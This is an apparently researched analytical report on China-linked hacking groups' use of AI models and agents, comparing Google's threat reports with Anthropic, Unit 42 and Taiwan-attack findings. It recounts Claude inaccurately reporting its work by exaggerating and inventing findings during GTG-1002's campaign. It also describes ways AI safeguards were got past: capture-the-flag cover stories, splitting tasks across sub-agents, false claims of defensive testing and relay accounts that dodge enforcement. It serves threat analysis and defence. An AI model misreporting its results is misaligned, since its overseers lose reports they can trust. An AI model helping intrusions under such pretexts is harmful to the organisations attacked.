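Resetting a password may not stop a model that is already running. Suppose an intruder uses a researcher's account to create a cloud machine and starts a model on it. The university notices a strange login and makes the researcher change the password. The model keeps running because the machine does not need that password. If the intruder also made a separate access key for the machine, they can still send it requests.

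Ticong therefore advises defenders to end the intruder's active sessions and replace exposed passwords and keys before deleting the machines. If they delete the machines first, the intruder may notice and use the remaining access to create new ones. Defenders also need to find out what else the account reached, since a stolen login that can start a GPU machine may also give access to research data.

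## Which other China-linked groups did the report describe, and how far did they get?

Besides UNC6508's suspected models, press accounts of the September report describe four uses of AI by China-linked hackers. Two unnamed groups tried to automate parts of an intrusion. Two named groups, Basin Castle and Ravine Castle, used AI as an assistant while people did the hacking. No account describes any of these groups running an AI agent inside a victim's network.

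### The automated testing framework

One espionage group used Gemini to try to design an automated framework for penetration testing. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers use many of the same techniques as hostile hackers, so a tool built for testing can also help attackers.

Mitchell said the group wanted its framework to observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks. According to SiliconANGLE, those tasks were port scanning, service parsing and other early intrusion work. Service parsing means using a computer's replies to identify the programs it is running, and often their versions.

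Free scanning programs have done both tasks for decades without AI. The new part would have been the judgement between scans. Suppose a scan of a university finds 300 computers that face the internet. An ordinary scanner lists them, and a person notices that one runs an old survey application and decides to look at it more closely. The group's framework would have left that decision to a model, run the next scan and given the model the result. That would have made the framework an agent, which is what CyberInsider calls it.

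SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider both report that the group got no further than trying to build the framework. Neither mentions a working version or a scan of a real target. Google disabled the assets connected with the effort. These were probably accounts and cloud projects, which SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) says Google disables whenever it links them to attackers.

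"No further" can describe only the work Google could see. The group may have kept its designs and continued with another company's model or one running on its own computers. It may also have been far from a working tool, since asking a chatbot for a design takes little skill or money. Even a finished tool would have covered only the first stage of an intrusion, and the group would still have needed someone to break in.

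### The exploitation pipeline

A separate China-linked group used AI development tools to work on an automated pipeline for the later stages of an attack, exploitation and post-exploitation. In such a pipeline, each program passes its results to the next. The group has a history of targeting government bodies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Cybersecurity Dive says the group used Claude, Gemini and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and managed them with a program called CC Switch. Ordinary programmers use CC Switch to move between AI coding tools without setting each one up again. According to Mitchell, the group had the models write exploit scripts, create spear-phishing lures (messages meant to trick a particular person) and fix errors.

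Using several companies' models makes the group's work harder for any one company to notice or stop. Google can check requests to Gemini, but only Anthropic can check those to Claude, and only OpenAI can check those to Codex. If the group asked one model for a script and another for an email, no company would see the whole plan. A group that lost its Gemini account could also keep using the other models. Google knew about the other models, so it probably had some evidence from outside Gemini.

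The accounts differ on how far the pipeline got. Cybersecurity Dive says the group "built" it, while Mitchell and SecurityWeek say only that the group was experimenting with tools to build one. Both could be fair if only some parts worked, but two of the three accounts support the weaker claim.

None of them shows that the group used the pipeline on a real target. They name no victim, describe no break-in, and do not say whether the group sent any of its lures. There are some hints that the work had gone beyond planning. Programmers usually look for errors in code they have already tried to run, though they may have run it only on a practice system, and hackers usually write spear-phishing lures with particular recipients in mind. Cybersecurity Dive also includes the case in a list of "campaigns", but the same list contains research and translation, so the word is weak evidence of an attack.

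It is also unclear how much AI the finished pipeline would have contained. If the models only wrote and corrected scripts, the pipeline would have followed fixed steps and run without any AI. It would have been an agent only if it also consulted a model during the attack and acted on the answers. The tasks that Mitchell and Cybersecurity Dive list are all consistent with ordinary scripts. The testing framework covered less of an intrusion but was designed to use AI more, with a model making decisions while it ran.

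The group may still have used agents to write its software. Coding tools such as Codex can edit files and run programs on a programmer's computer with little supervision. In that case, the agent would have run on the hackers' own machines rather than explored a victim's network.

Mitchell reports that Google disabled accounts and other assets in several of the campaigns it described, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. It is unclear from the sources whether this group was among those Google disrupted.

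### Basin Castle

Basin Castle is Google's new name for a group it used to call TEMP.Hex, according to the table of names Google Threat Intelligence Group added to its July announcement. Many other security companies call it Mustang Panda. The public case for a Chinese link is stronger for Basin Castle than for UNC6508. In January 2025 the US Justice Department said China's government had paid Mustang Panda to develop a version of PlugX, malware that the FBI had removed from more than 4,000 American computers.

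SecurityWeek describes Basin Castle using language models at several stages of its work:

- **Reconnaissance.** It asked models to help profile high-value targets.
- **Phishing.** It used them to draft lures and translate them for readers in particular places.
- **Malware.** It had them write custom malware and obfuscate it, which means disguising the code so that security software and analysts have more trouble recognising it.
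- **Post-exploitation.** It asked for help in fixing its commands.

The last of these comes closest to a live intrusion. A hacker who needs help with a post-exploitation command has probably just seen it fail, either on a victim's computer or on a practice one. They can describe the error to a chatbot, read the suggestion and try again. The model runs outside the network and affects it only if the hacker follows its advice. A defender who searched the victim's machines would find the commands but no sign of AI.

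SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive do not report which models Basin Castle used, whether it infected anyone with the malware it wrote with them, or what Google did about the group. If the group used Gemini, Google's usual practice would have been to close its accounts.

### Ravine Castle

According to SecurityWeek, Ravine Castle used Gemini for an even wider range of work, from gathering intelligence and developing the means of attack to influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. The group generated politically charged propaganda and researched how to make data leaks anonymous before passing them to journalists and social media influencers.

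This research would be useful for a "hack and leak" operation, in which hackers steal private documents and arrange for others to publish them without revealing the source. Leaking usually has a drawback for an espionage group, because publication alerts the victim to the theft. SecurityWeek doesn't connect Ravine Castle with any leak, so the research is evidence only that the group was interested in one. The article also doesn't say what the propaganda was about or whether anyone saw it. Mitchell, writing about Russian and Iranian activity, reports that AI had made influence work more productive but had not yet brought a major advance.

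Ravine Castle's identity is somewhat uncertain. SecurityWeek gives APT24 as another name for the group, while Google's July table lists Ravine Castle as the new name for UNC1088. Neither the table nor Malpedia's *UNC1088* mentions APT24. SecurityWeek and the table could both be correct if Google concluded that UNC1088 and APT24 were the same hackers, but the table does not confirm this.

If SecurityWeek is right, Ravine Castle was an established espionage group long before it used Gemini. TechNadu's *Chinese APT24 Cyberespionage Campaign Targets Taiwan with BADAUDIO Malware* describes how APT24 began by planting malicious code in websites and later moved to supply chain attacks, in which hackers reach targets through a company the targets rely on. In at least one case, the group's BADAUDIO malware delivered Cobalt Strike Beacon, part of a commercial penetration-testing product that hackers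 often misuse.

The press accounts name no other China-linked hacking group in the September report. They do describe campaigns to distill Google's models, which means training new models on their answers. Some of these campaigns used more than 100 million prompts. SecurityWeek points readers to a US government account of Chinese distillation of American models, but neither it nor Mitchell says who was behind the campaigns against Google.

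Groups that the report doesn't name were probably also using AI as an assistant. Hultquist told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

### The cases by type of use

The table sorts the China-linked cases by what the AI did, from helping a person to acting in a victim's network.

| Type of use | China-linked cases | How far they got | Google's response |
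|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Basin Castle; Ravine Castle | Help with several stages of an attack; people carried out the work | General practice of disabling accounts and projects |
| Attempted automation | Testing framework (unnamed group) | An attempt to build it | Disabled the associated assets |
| Attempted automation | Exploitation pipeline (separate unnamed group) | Experiments, or "built" according to Cybersecurity Dive; no known victim | None specified for this group |
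| Model deployed in a victim's network | UNC6508 (suspected) | Models in place; tasks unknown | None specified for the models |
| Agent acting in a victim's network | None | None | None |

The last category is the only one with no cases in Google's September findings, and it is the one the merged headlines described. Anthropic had already reported such a case involving Chinese hackers in 2025.

A group that combined a working framework with a model in a breached cloud would have most of what it needed to fill the last row. The accounts do not connect UNC6508 with either automation project, but they also don't name the groups behind those projects, so they don't rule out a connection.

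### What Google meant by "fully autonomous"

AI agents did attack real targets in the six-hour criminal campaign, but Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines in use "in the wild", meaning outside a laboratory. Accounts of that statement differ, and how much it rules out depends on which one is accurate.

CyberInsider's account, the most detailed, says GTIG had not seen hackers use pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days, from end to end, against real targets. In such a pipeline, an AI system would find a new flaw, work out how to exploit it and attack a target without a person directing the steps. The six-hour campaign had real victims but falls well short of that. CyberInsider notes that its techniques were not new.

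SiliconANGLE's version covers attack pipelines of any kind, and Morris similarly writes that Google had not seen completely automated hacking campaigns. The six-hour campaign comes closer to being an exception to these claims. Its agents scanned for targets, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. But the attacker had already broken into the cloud where they ran and supplied the prompt and instructions. Google could reasonably call that highly automated but not fully autonomous.

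Neither Chinese automation project would count under either version, because there is no evidence that the hackers used them against a real target. UNC6508's models were in real victims' clouds, but nobody has shown that the models attacked anything.

The word "fully" also excludes an operation in which agents did nine-tenths of the work and a person approved the remaining steps, though the victim might notice little difference. Morris adds that nobody had publicly identified a government operation run entirely by AI agents, but agents could likewise still have been largely running some operations. Mitchell reports that the research describes the change as incremental, with hackers adding AI to existing methods to work faster and with less human effort.

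The statement was also limited to what Google had observed, and a pipeline that used only local models could have escaped its notice.

Google's November edition superseded at least the broad version of the claim. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that an AI framework had turned software flaws into working attacks by itself and that the attacks were real. The narrower version, that Google had not seen an AI system both find and exploit zero-days in the wild, could still hold if the flaws were already public. The hackers whom Otto described as running the first fully automated attack were Russian-speaking, so that case does not supply the missing example of a China-linked group.

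## What had Google said before about Chinese groups' use of AI?

All four of Google's reports on AI misuse before the September 2026 edition mention China-linked hackers. In the earliest, from January 2025, they used Gemini much as an office IT department might. By May 2026, Google was describing a suspected China-linked group that had run ready-made AI agents against two organisations in Asia. Neither of the automation projects in the September report is known to have got that far. But Google was also using more kinds of evidence by then, so some of the change between reports may be due to Google seeing more of what the hackers did.

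### January 2025: help with ordinary tasks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examines what government-backed hackers typed into the Gemini web application. Analysts started from groups Google already tracked and looked for their activity on Gemini. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place over the course of 2024.

The analysts found more than 20 China-backed groups using Gemini, compared with more than ten backed by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. Iranian groups used it the most, though.

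The Chinese groups researched the US military and American IT companies, and looked up the internet domains of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies. Many of their questions were about what to do after a break-in. One group wanted to install an add-in for Microsoft Outlook on every computer in a network without users noticing. Google Threat Intelligence Group compared the groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. A real administrator could have asked many of the same questions, and Google judged the questions malicious largely because it knew who was asking them.

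Gemini was less useful for more ambitious requests. One Chinese group failed to get its help taking apart a security product. APT41, another China-backed group, asked about the servers Gemini runs on and got only public information. Some hackers tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They copied most of these from the internet, and Gemini refused.

GTIG concluded that AI made hackers faster without giving them new capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not seen government-backed groups use AI to discover new software flaws. In the vast majority of cases, the hackers asked for help with their own work rather than telling a model or agent to carry out part of an attack.

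GTIG also said in the report that Russian groups used Gemini very little, and suggested that they might be running models on their own computers to avoid monitoring. More than a year and a half later, Google reported a suspected Chinese case of this, involving UNC6508.

### November 2025: one campaign, several stages

In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked group that had used Gemini at several stages of one intrusion campaign. The group used it to study targets and research phishing, and once inside a victim's system, asked it for help with lateral movement, command and control, and exfiltration. Chinese groups had asked about most of these subjects in 2024 too, but Google had not followed any one group through a campaign in its January report.

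The group also used Gemini to learn about systems it did not know well, including cloud infrastructure. It had access tokens for machines in Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them, presumably to get deeper into a victim's environment or to steal data. A hacker who knows Windows well may know little about cloud platforms, and a chatbot can help them learn faster. The hackers still carried out the steps themselves, and GTIG classed the case as a gain in productivity rather than a new capability.

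Another China-linked group found a way around Gemini's safeguards. It asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already compromised, and Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems, and Gemini gave it useful advice. The group kept using this story for several weeks, according to the Google newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025). In January, Google had seen no original or persistent attempts to trick the model.

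That November, Google mainly claimed that hackers had begun using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. This claim was not based on the Chinese cases, as the malware Google caught querying a language model during a live operation belonged to APT28, a Russian group. GTIG reported that the Chinese group APT41 had asked Gemini in August 2025 for help with disguising code and with the code for several tools, including one for controlling hacked machines.

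### February 2026: interest in agents

The February 2026 edition, on the last quarter of 2025, covered agents in more detail. APT31, a group based in China, told Gemini that it was a security expert and had it analyse vulnerabilities and write test plans. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the work concerned specific targets in the United States.

In one case APT31 said it was trying out Hexstrike, open-source software that lets a language model operate security-testing tools. The group was posing as a researcher at the time, so its remark is weaker evidence than a record of the software running. APT31 also asked Gemini to analyse test results, which suggests somebody had already probed the targets. GTIG does not say whether a person or a model ran those tests, and it reports no break-in.

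UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week at every stage of its attacks. The group used it to fix code, do research and develop tools for intrusions, although Gemini refused requests that broke Google's rules. UNC795 also used Gemini to create a tool that would audit code with AI, which GTIG took as a likely sign of interest in agents. Google's report clearly attributes the use on "multiple days a week" to UNC795, although CyberScoop attributes it to a North Korean group.

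Two other groups used AI in more familiar ways. APT41 gave Gemini the documentation for open-source tools and asked it to explain the tools. Temp.Hex, which Google now calls Basin Castle, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information about particular people, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group attack anyone as a direct result, but soon afterwards the group included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign.

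GTIG still saw no breakthrough that changed the overall threat. CyberScoop reported no instances of state groups using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, the way Chinese hackers had used Claude in the case Anthropic reported in 2025. That was the reporter's reading of the findings, and it covered only Gemini, so it did not rule out a state group automating an attack with another model.

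### May 2026: agents against real targets

Three months later, Google described a suspected China-linked group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group used the Hexstrike software that APT31 had mentioned, along with Strix, a multi-agent framework for penetration testing.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Hexstrike ran with a memory system that recorded the target's exposed computers and services. The agent used this record to decide which scanning tool to run next. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

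Before the September report, at least one suspected Chinese group had already used software written by other people instead of building its own agent. Someone who saw only the September coverage could think that Chinese groups were still struggling to build their first agent, because one group had got no further than trying to design a testing framework.

The agents in the May case attacked real targets, but there is no evidence that they operated inside a victim's network. GTIG describes them doing reconnaissance and checking for vulnerabilities, both of which hackers can do from outside. It does not say whether the agents got into either organisation, which model they used or how closely a person supervised them.

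The May report also described hackers using AI to look for software flaws. UNC2814, the group that had Gemini act as a senior security auditor, was researching the built-in software of TP-Link devices and programs that use a particular file-transfer standard. Other hackers experimented with an add-on for Claude's coding tool that contained more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting platform. GTIG says such cases can help a model find logic errors in code that it might otherwise miss.

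GTIG discusses the WooYun add-on in a passage about Chinese and North Korean groups but does not say who used it, or who tried the agent tools OpenClaw and OneClaw on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. The clearest example of large-scale research came from the North Korean group APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check code for exploiting them. Criminals had the first zero-day exploit that Google believes hackers developed with AI. The report shows strong interest among Chinese groups in finding flaws with AI, but no confirmed discovery by them.

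APT27, another China-linked group, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages an obfuscation network. GTIG inferred this from the program's settings, which routed traffic through three relays and listed routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices as supported equipment. UNC6508 had used a similar network to hide its logins, but Google does not connect the two groups.

### Disguised access to commercial models

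The May report also described a growing supply of tools for using commercial models anonymously. UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use a public script that automatically opens premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script's makers say it can also bypass checks against automated sign-ups.

UNC5673 used relay software that combines accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group says UNC5673 overlaps notably with Temp.Hex and has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia.

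Suppose ten hackers share 30 accounts through a relay. Each AI company sees only some of the accounts, and each account carries only part of the work. The requests arrive from the relay's address rather than the hackers'. If a company closes five accounts, the relay sends the work through the other 25. GTIG suggests that AI companies can look for network data associated with these relay services.

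Using a relay is not in itself evidence of espionage. In February, GTIG noted that two platforms for managing access to AI models were popular with people facing national censorship. Other customers may want to share the cost.

Pooled accounts hide less than a local model does, because the requests still reach the AI company, which may later be able to link them. A model running on a victim's machines leaves no record in Gemini's logs.

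### What was new in September?

The table compares the most advanced China-linked use of AI in each report.

| Report | Activity covered | Google's evidence | Most advanced China-linked use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2024 | Mainly prompts to the Gemini web application | Technical help, including with work inside breached networks |
| November 2025 | Mostly 2025 | Gemini and wider tracking of hackers | Advice at several stages of one campaign |
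| February 2026 | October to December 2025 | Gemini, with more links to real attacks | Test plans for US targets; an AI code auditor |
| May 2026 | Since the February report | Gemini, Mandiant investigations and GTIG research | Agents used against two Asian organisations |
| September 2026 | Mostly April to June 2026 | Much the same mix as in May | Models in victims' clouds (suspected); attempts to build automated tools |

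The September report's main addition was the suspected use of open-weight models in breached cloud environments. None of the four earlier reports describes a China-linked group running a model this way.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) concluded that hackers were struggling to develop their own AI models and relied on established ones. It had investigated Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, and found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. UNC6508, however, would not have needed to develop a model, since it could download a finished one.

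One group in the September report tried to design its own framework to scan targets, which none of the earlier reports describes a Chinese group doing. Chinese groups had, however, already shown interest in agents and used ready-made ones, and UNC795 had worked on its own code auditor. The other group's use of Claude, Gemini and Codex for its attack pipeline resembles UNC5673's use of several companies' models in May.

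Most of what Basin Castle and Ravine Castle did with AI was similar to what GTIG described in its January 2025 report. Ravine Castle was unusual in combining intrusion work with propaganda. The January report covered government hackers and influence operations separately, and GTIG attributed about three quarters of the China-linked influence activity on Gemini to one group, DRAGONBRIDGE.

The September edition also noted a rise in attempts to steal AI research. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* dates the increase to the second quarter of 2026, though UNC6508 was already interested in AI research before then.

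### Did the hackers change, or did Google see more?

Gemini prompts are the best guide to how hackers' behaviour changed, because Google had access to them throughout. In 2024 hackers mostly copied published jailbreaks or repeated a refused request. By 2025 they were inventing cover stories and keeping them up for weeks. Prompts from late 2025 also show Chinese groups' interest in AI agents. These changes are probably real, although Google may have caused some of them by refusing requests, which gave hackers a reason to invent better stories.

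APT41's use of Gemini changed little across the January 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 reports, with the later two showing mostly help with code and tools. Basin Castle's use seems to have broadened from profiling people in the February report to malware and post-exploitation in September, but GTIG may have known about the other uses earlier and left them out of the February report.

The agents in the May report and the local models in the September report are harder to interpret because Google's evidence for them probably came at least partly from outside Gemini. The January 2025 study mentioned some other AI tools but relied mainly on Gemini prompts, which could have revealed a model like UNC6508's only if the group had asked Gemini about it. Another group could have run a model in a victim's cloud in 2024 without Google noticing. Google reported the practice in September 2026, but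 nobody outside the group knows when it began.

The January report counted the groups from each country, while later reports describe selected cases without giving totals. The drop from more than 20 Chinese groups in January's count to four named in February's report therefore doesn't show whether Chinese use of Gemini fell or grew. The reports also cover different lengths of time, from a single quarter to a whole year. Because Google leaves some groups unnamed, the group that used agents in May could be one of those trying to build automated tools in September.

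Google's enforcement also affects the record, because hackers who lose an account have a reason to switch to pooled accounts, another company's model or a local one. A drop in Chinese activity on Gemini could mean that hackers were using less AI, or that they had moved to where Google cannot see them. The espionage groups that take the most care to stay hidden are probably the most likely to move.

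## What have other investigators found Chinese operators doing with AI agents?

Other investigators have described AI agents working inside victims' networks, though no China-linked group in Google's September report is known to have used one this way. The fullest account is still of a 2025 campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations. In 2026 investigators reported two operations by Chinese-speaking hackers with no proven tie to the state, and an intrusion of unconfirmed origin into Taiwanese government systems.

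### How GTG-1002 organised its agents

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent and published its report in November. It judged the hackers to be a Chinese state-sponsored group and named them GTG-1002. Their first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and says the hackers got into major technology companies and government agencies.

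The hackers built their framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can write and run programs. They connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model use outside tools. Claude could then run commands on machines set up for security testing, operate a web browser, inspect code and check whether an attack had worked. Most of the tools were open-source software used by professional security testers, and the hackers wrote their own code to connect them.

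Claude acted as the orchestrator and broke an attack into small jobs, such as scanning for a flaw or testing a password. Other instances of Claude, the sub-agents, did the jobs and returned the results. The framework kept a record of each target and used the latest results to choose the next job, so it could work on several targets at once and resume an operation days later.

Dividing the work also helped the hackers get past Claude's safety training. Testing a password is a normal part of a security audit, and a sub-agent given only that job had no information showing that the password was stolen. The hackers falsely told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive testing. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems.

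Anthropic gives two examples of how people and agents shared the work. In the first, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. It wrote a report, which a person read before approving the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

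In the second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials and looked for the accounts with the most privileges. It created a backdoor account, downloaded the data and sorted it by its likely value as intelligence. This took two to six hours. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving which data to take.

### What the people decided

People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen passwords to reach other machines, and which data to take and keep. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that people were involved only at "a few critical chokepoints", according to The Verge. At those points, they told Claude to continue or stop, or asked whether it was sure of a result.

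The approvals may have given people less control than this suggests. In the database example, Claude created the backdoor account and downloaded the data before anyone reviewed its work.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the hackers had to check Claude's results.

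### How much of the work did AI do?

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. It based the figure on the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, several per second, which nobody could do by hand.

This is good evidence that the software was not waiting for a person at each step. It is weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic does not define a unit of work. The figure could be a share of requests, tasks or hours. Anthropic's two examples allow a rough check by time:

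people's share = people's time ÷ (people's time + Claude's time)

In the database example, if the person spent ten minutes and Claude spent an hour, the person's share of the total time was 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. If the person spent two minutes and Claude spent four hours, it was less than 1%. By this measure, Claude did at least 86% of the work in both cases, which fits or exceeds Anthropic's estimate.

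But the examples leave out the time people spent building the framework and choosing targets, and probably much of the time they spent checking false results. Counting a few weeks of programming could greatly lower AI's share of the work. The estimate also measures effort rather than success, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a minority of the roughly 30 targets.

Critics also objected that Anthropic's report left out the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints found in the investigation. Security companies usually publish these so that others can search their own networks for the same intruders. Without them, other companies could not use the report to look for GTG-1002 or to work out whether they already tracked the group under another name. The report also doesn't explain why Anthropic thinks the Chinese state sponsored the hackers.

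Anthropic's report may lack indicators partly because hackers who rely on standard tools leave few distinctive files. Anthropic also says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and other companies, so it may have seen less need to publish indicators. But the hackers must have connected from somewhere, and the report gives no IP addresses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds more evidence of this kind, listing technical indicators for several groups. It also describes the 2025 campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the original report.

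The missing indicators make it hard to check who GTG-1002 was. They matter less for judging whether agents can do this kind of work, because investigators have since recovered similar frameworks from hackers' servers.

### A team in Changsha

Anthropic's September report also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One operator had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

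The group used Claude on several projects at once. In its "agent swarms", a lead agent divided reconnaissance and post-exploitation work among many sub-agents. Saved files carried target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected documents from websites, including public US military and government sites.

The group also used agents to look for new software flaws. The agents took apart the software of network and security devices, guessed where a flaw might be and wrote code to exploit it. They tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. This testing would have filtered out many of the invented results that caused problems for GTG-1002. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several previously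 unknown flaws in a major security product.

GTG-10007's work comes close to the zero-day pipeline that CyberInsider says Google had not seen. It attacked several government organisations through the same kinds of devices it was studying, but in a separate workflow. Anthropic does not say whether those attacks succeeded or used the new flaws.

The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Yet according to Anthropic, the operators did hands-on work only on victims in China.

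That is an odd choice for a state espionage unit. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the documents it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but does not say the state directed or paid for it. Students practising on nearby targets, or a contractor gathering material to sell, could have left much the same evidence.

### A lone operator using DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking operator in the southern city of Zhuhai who had tried to automate attacks with Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the decisions, and the operator sent it instructions through Telegram.

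Unit 42 recovered the log of a session from 7 May and found no human instructions in it after the first task. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers on the internet and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because of how the server was set up.

The agent then decided that Langflow had too few users to be worth more effort. It compared ten product families and chose n8n, a program for automating routine work, which had severe known flaws and ran on about 647,000 servers on the internet, some 25,000 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. It failed again because the only way in it found required a login. A scan of more than 50 other servers also found no way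 in.

All the successes Unit 42 confirmed came from the operator's manual work. The operator used conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. The operator also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia, whereas the agent had targeted Chinese servers indiscriminately.

Unit 42 nevertheless describes the setup as a working "end-to-end" autonomous capability and says the attacks failed by a narrow margin. The log shows that the agent chose a new target after a failure, which a script with fixed steps could not have done. But the agent never got into a system, so its abilities in the later stages were not tested. A login requirement is also an ordinary protection, so the margin seems wider than Unit 42 suggests.

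When a Telegram command led the agent to start a file server, it shared the operator's entire home folder, so Unit 42 could read the access keys, target lists and session logs.

Unit 42 calls the operator an opportunist and self-described security researcher, and does not link them to the Chinese state. More than a billion people speak Chinese, including criminals, students and security professionals, so an operator's language is weak evidence of who employs them.

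Using a Chinese model is even weaker evidence that an operator is Chinese, since anyone can use one. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group that also combined Hermes with DeepSeek's models. Its operator wrote to the agent in Russian.

### Eight agents in Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli AI company Dream published the original research on an early July attack against a Taiwanese government network. Dream did not attribute the attack to any state. In early September, a story circulated that a China-linked group had used eight AI agents in the attack. Security Arsenal called the group state-sponsored and dated the attack to July 2025, a year too early.

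Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said overseas hackers had used AI agents to target government agencies (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). The case therefore has public confirmation from the victim's side, which GTG-1002 lacks.

Dream found the attackers' workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The attackers' framework combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent platform, and ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, each with a different target or technique. In 12 waves over about four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

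They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026). *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (Ynetnews, 2026) names the justice ministry as another target.

Dream and the ministry differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream describes a system that researched new techniques when blocked and adapted without human help. The ministry called the attack a "hybrid" of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

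Dream and the ministry may have been looking at different evidence. Dream had the attackers' files, which might not record what a person did by hand on another computer. The ministry could examine the victims' systems, where a command from an agent can look just like one from a person. The ministry also said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). That statement neither confirms nor contradicts Dream's count of stolen records.

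CNN reports that experts believe the Taiwan attack was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. GTG-1002 had used agents to get into government agencies the year before, so this is true only if a few minutes of human approval mean that campaign was not fully autonomous. The Taiwan attack came just after the months that Google's September report mostly covers, so it does not contradict Google's statement about autonomous attacks.

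Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed the suspected link to China. Experts told CNN that documents connected with the attack were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. This is a better clue than the Chinese language alone because Taiwan uses traditional characters, but Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia also use simplified characters. The experts said the attackers could be public or private.

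Dream named no actor or group, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*, despite the article's headline. Paganini (2026) also uses "China-Linked" in the headline of *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, but refers to "suspected Chinese hackers" in the article.

### Other findings from 2026

A small security company described another such operator in October. According to VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, one person ran 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days against governments and companies in Asia, and reached 48 systems. The operator ran them all from a single server, which they had left exposed to the internet.

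The Zhuhai operator also left a server exposed. Investigators learn most about hackers who make this mistake, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. A disciplined espionage group could be using agents without leaving evidence for researchers to find.

Other reports describe established Chinese groups that used AI to write code, much as Basin Castle did. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes how Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that attacks governments and defence organisations, used AI to improve public attack code, which could then scan for vulnerable websites on a large scale. The group had also installed Trae, an AI coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, on the server it used to control hacked machines. A second China-aligned group, Earth Naga, used AI to develop malware.

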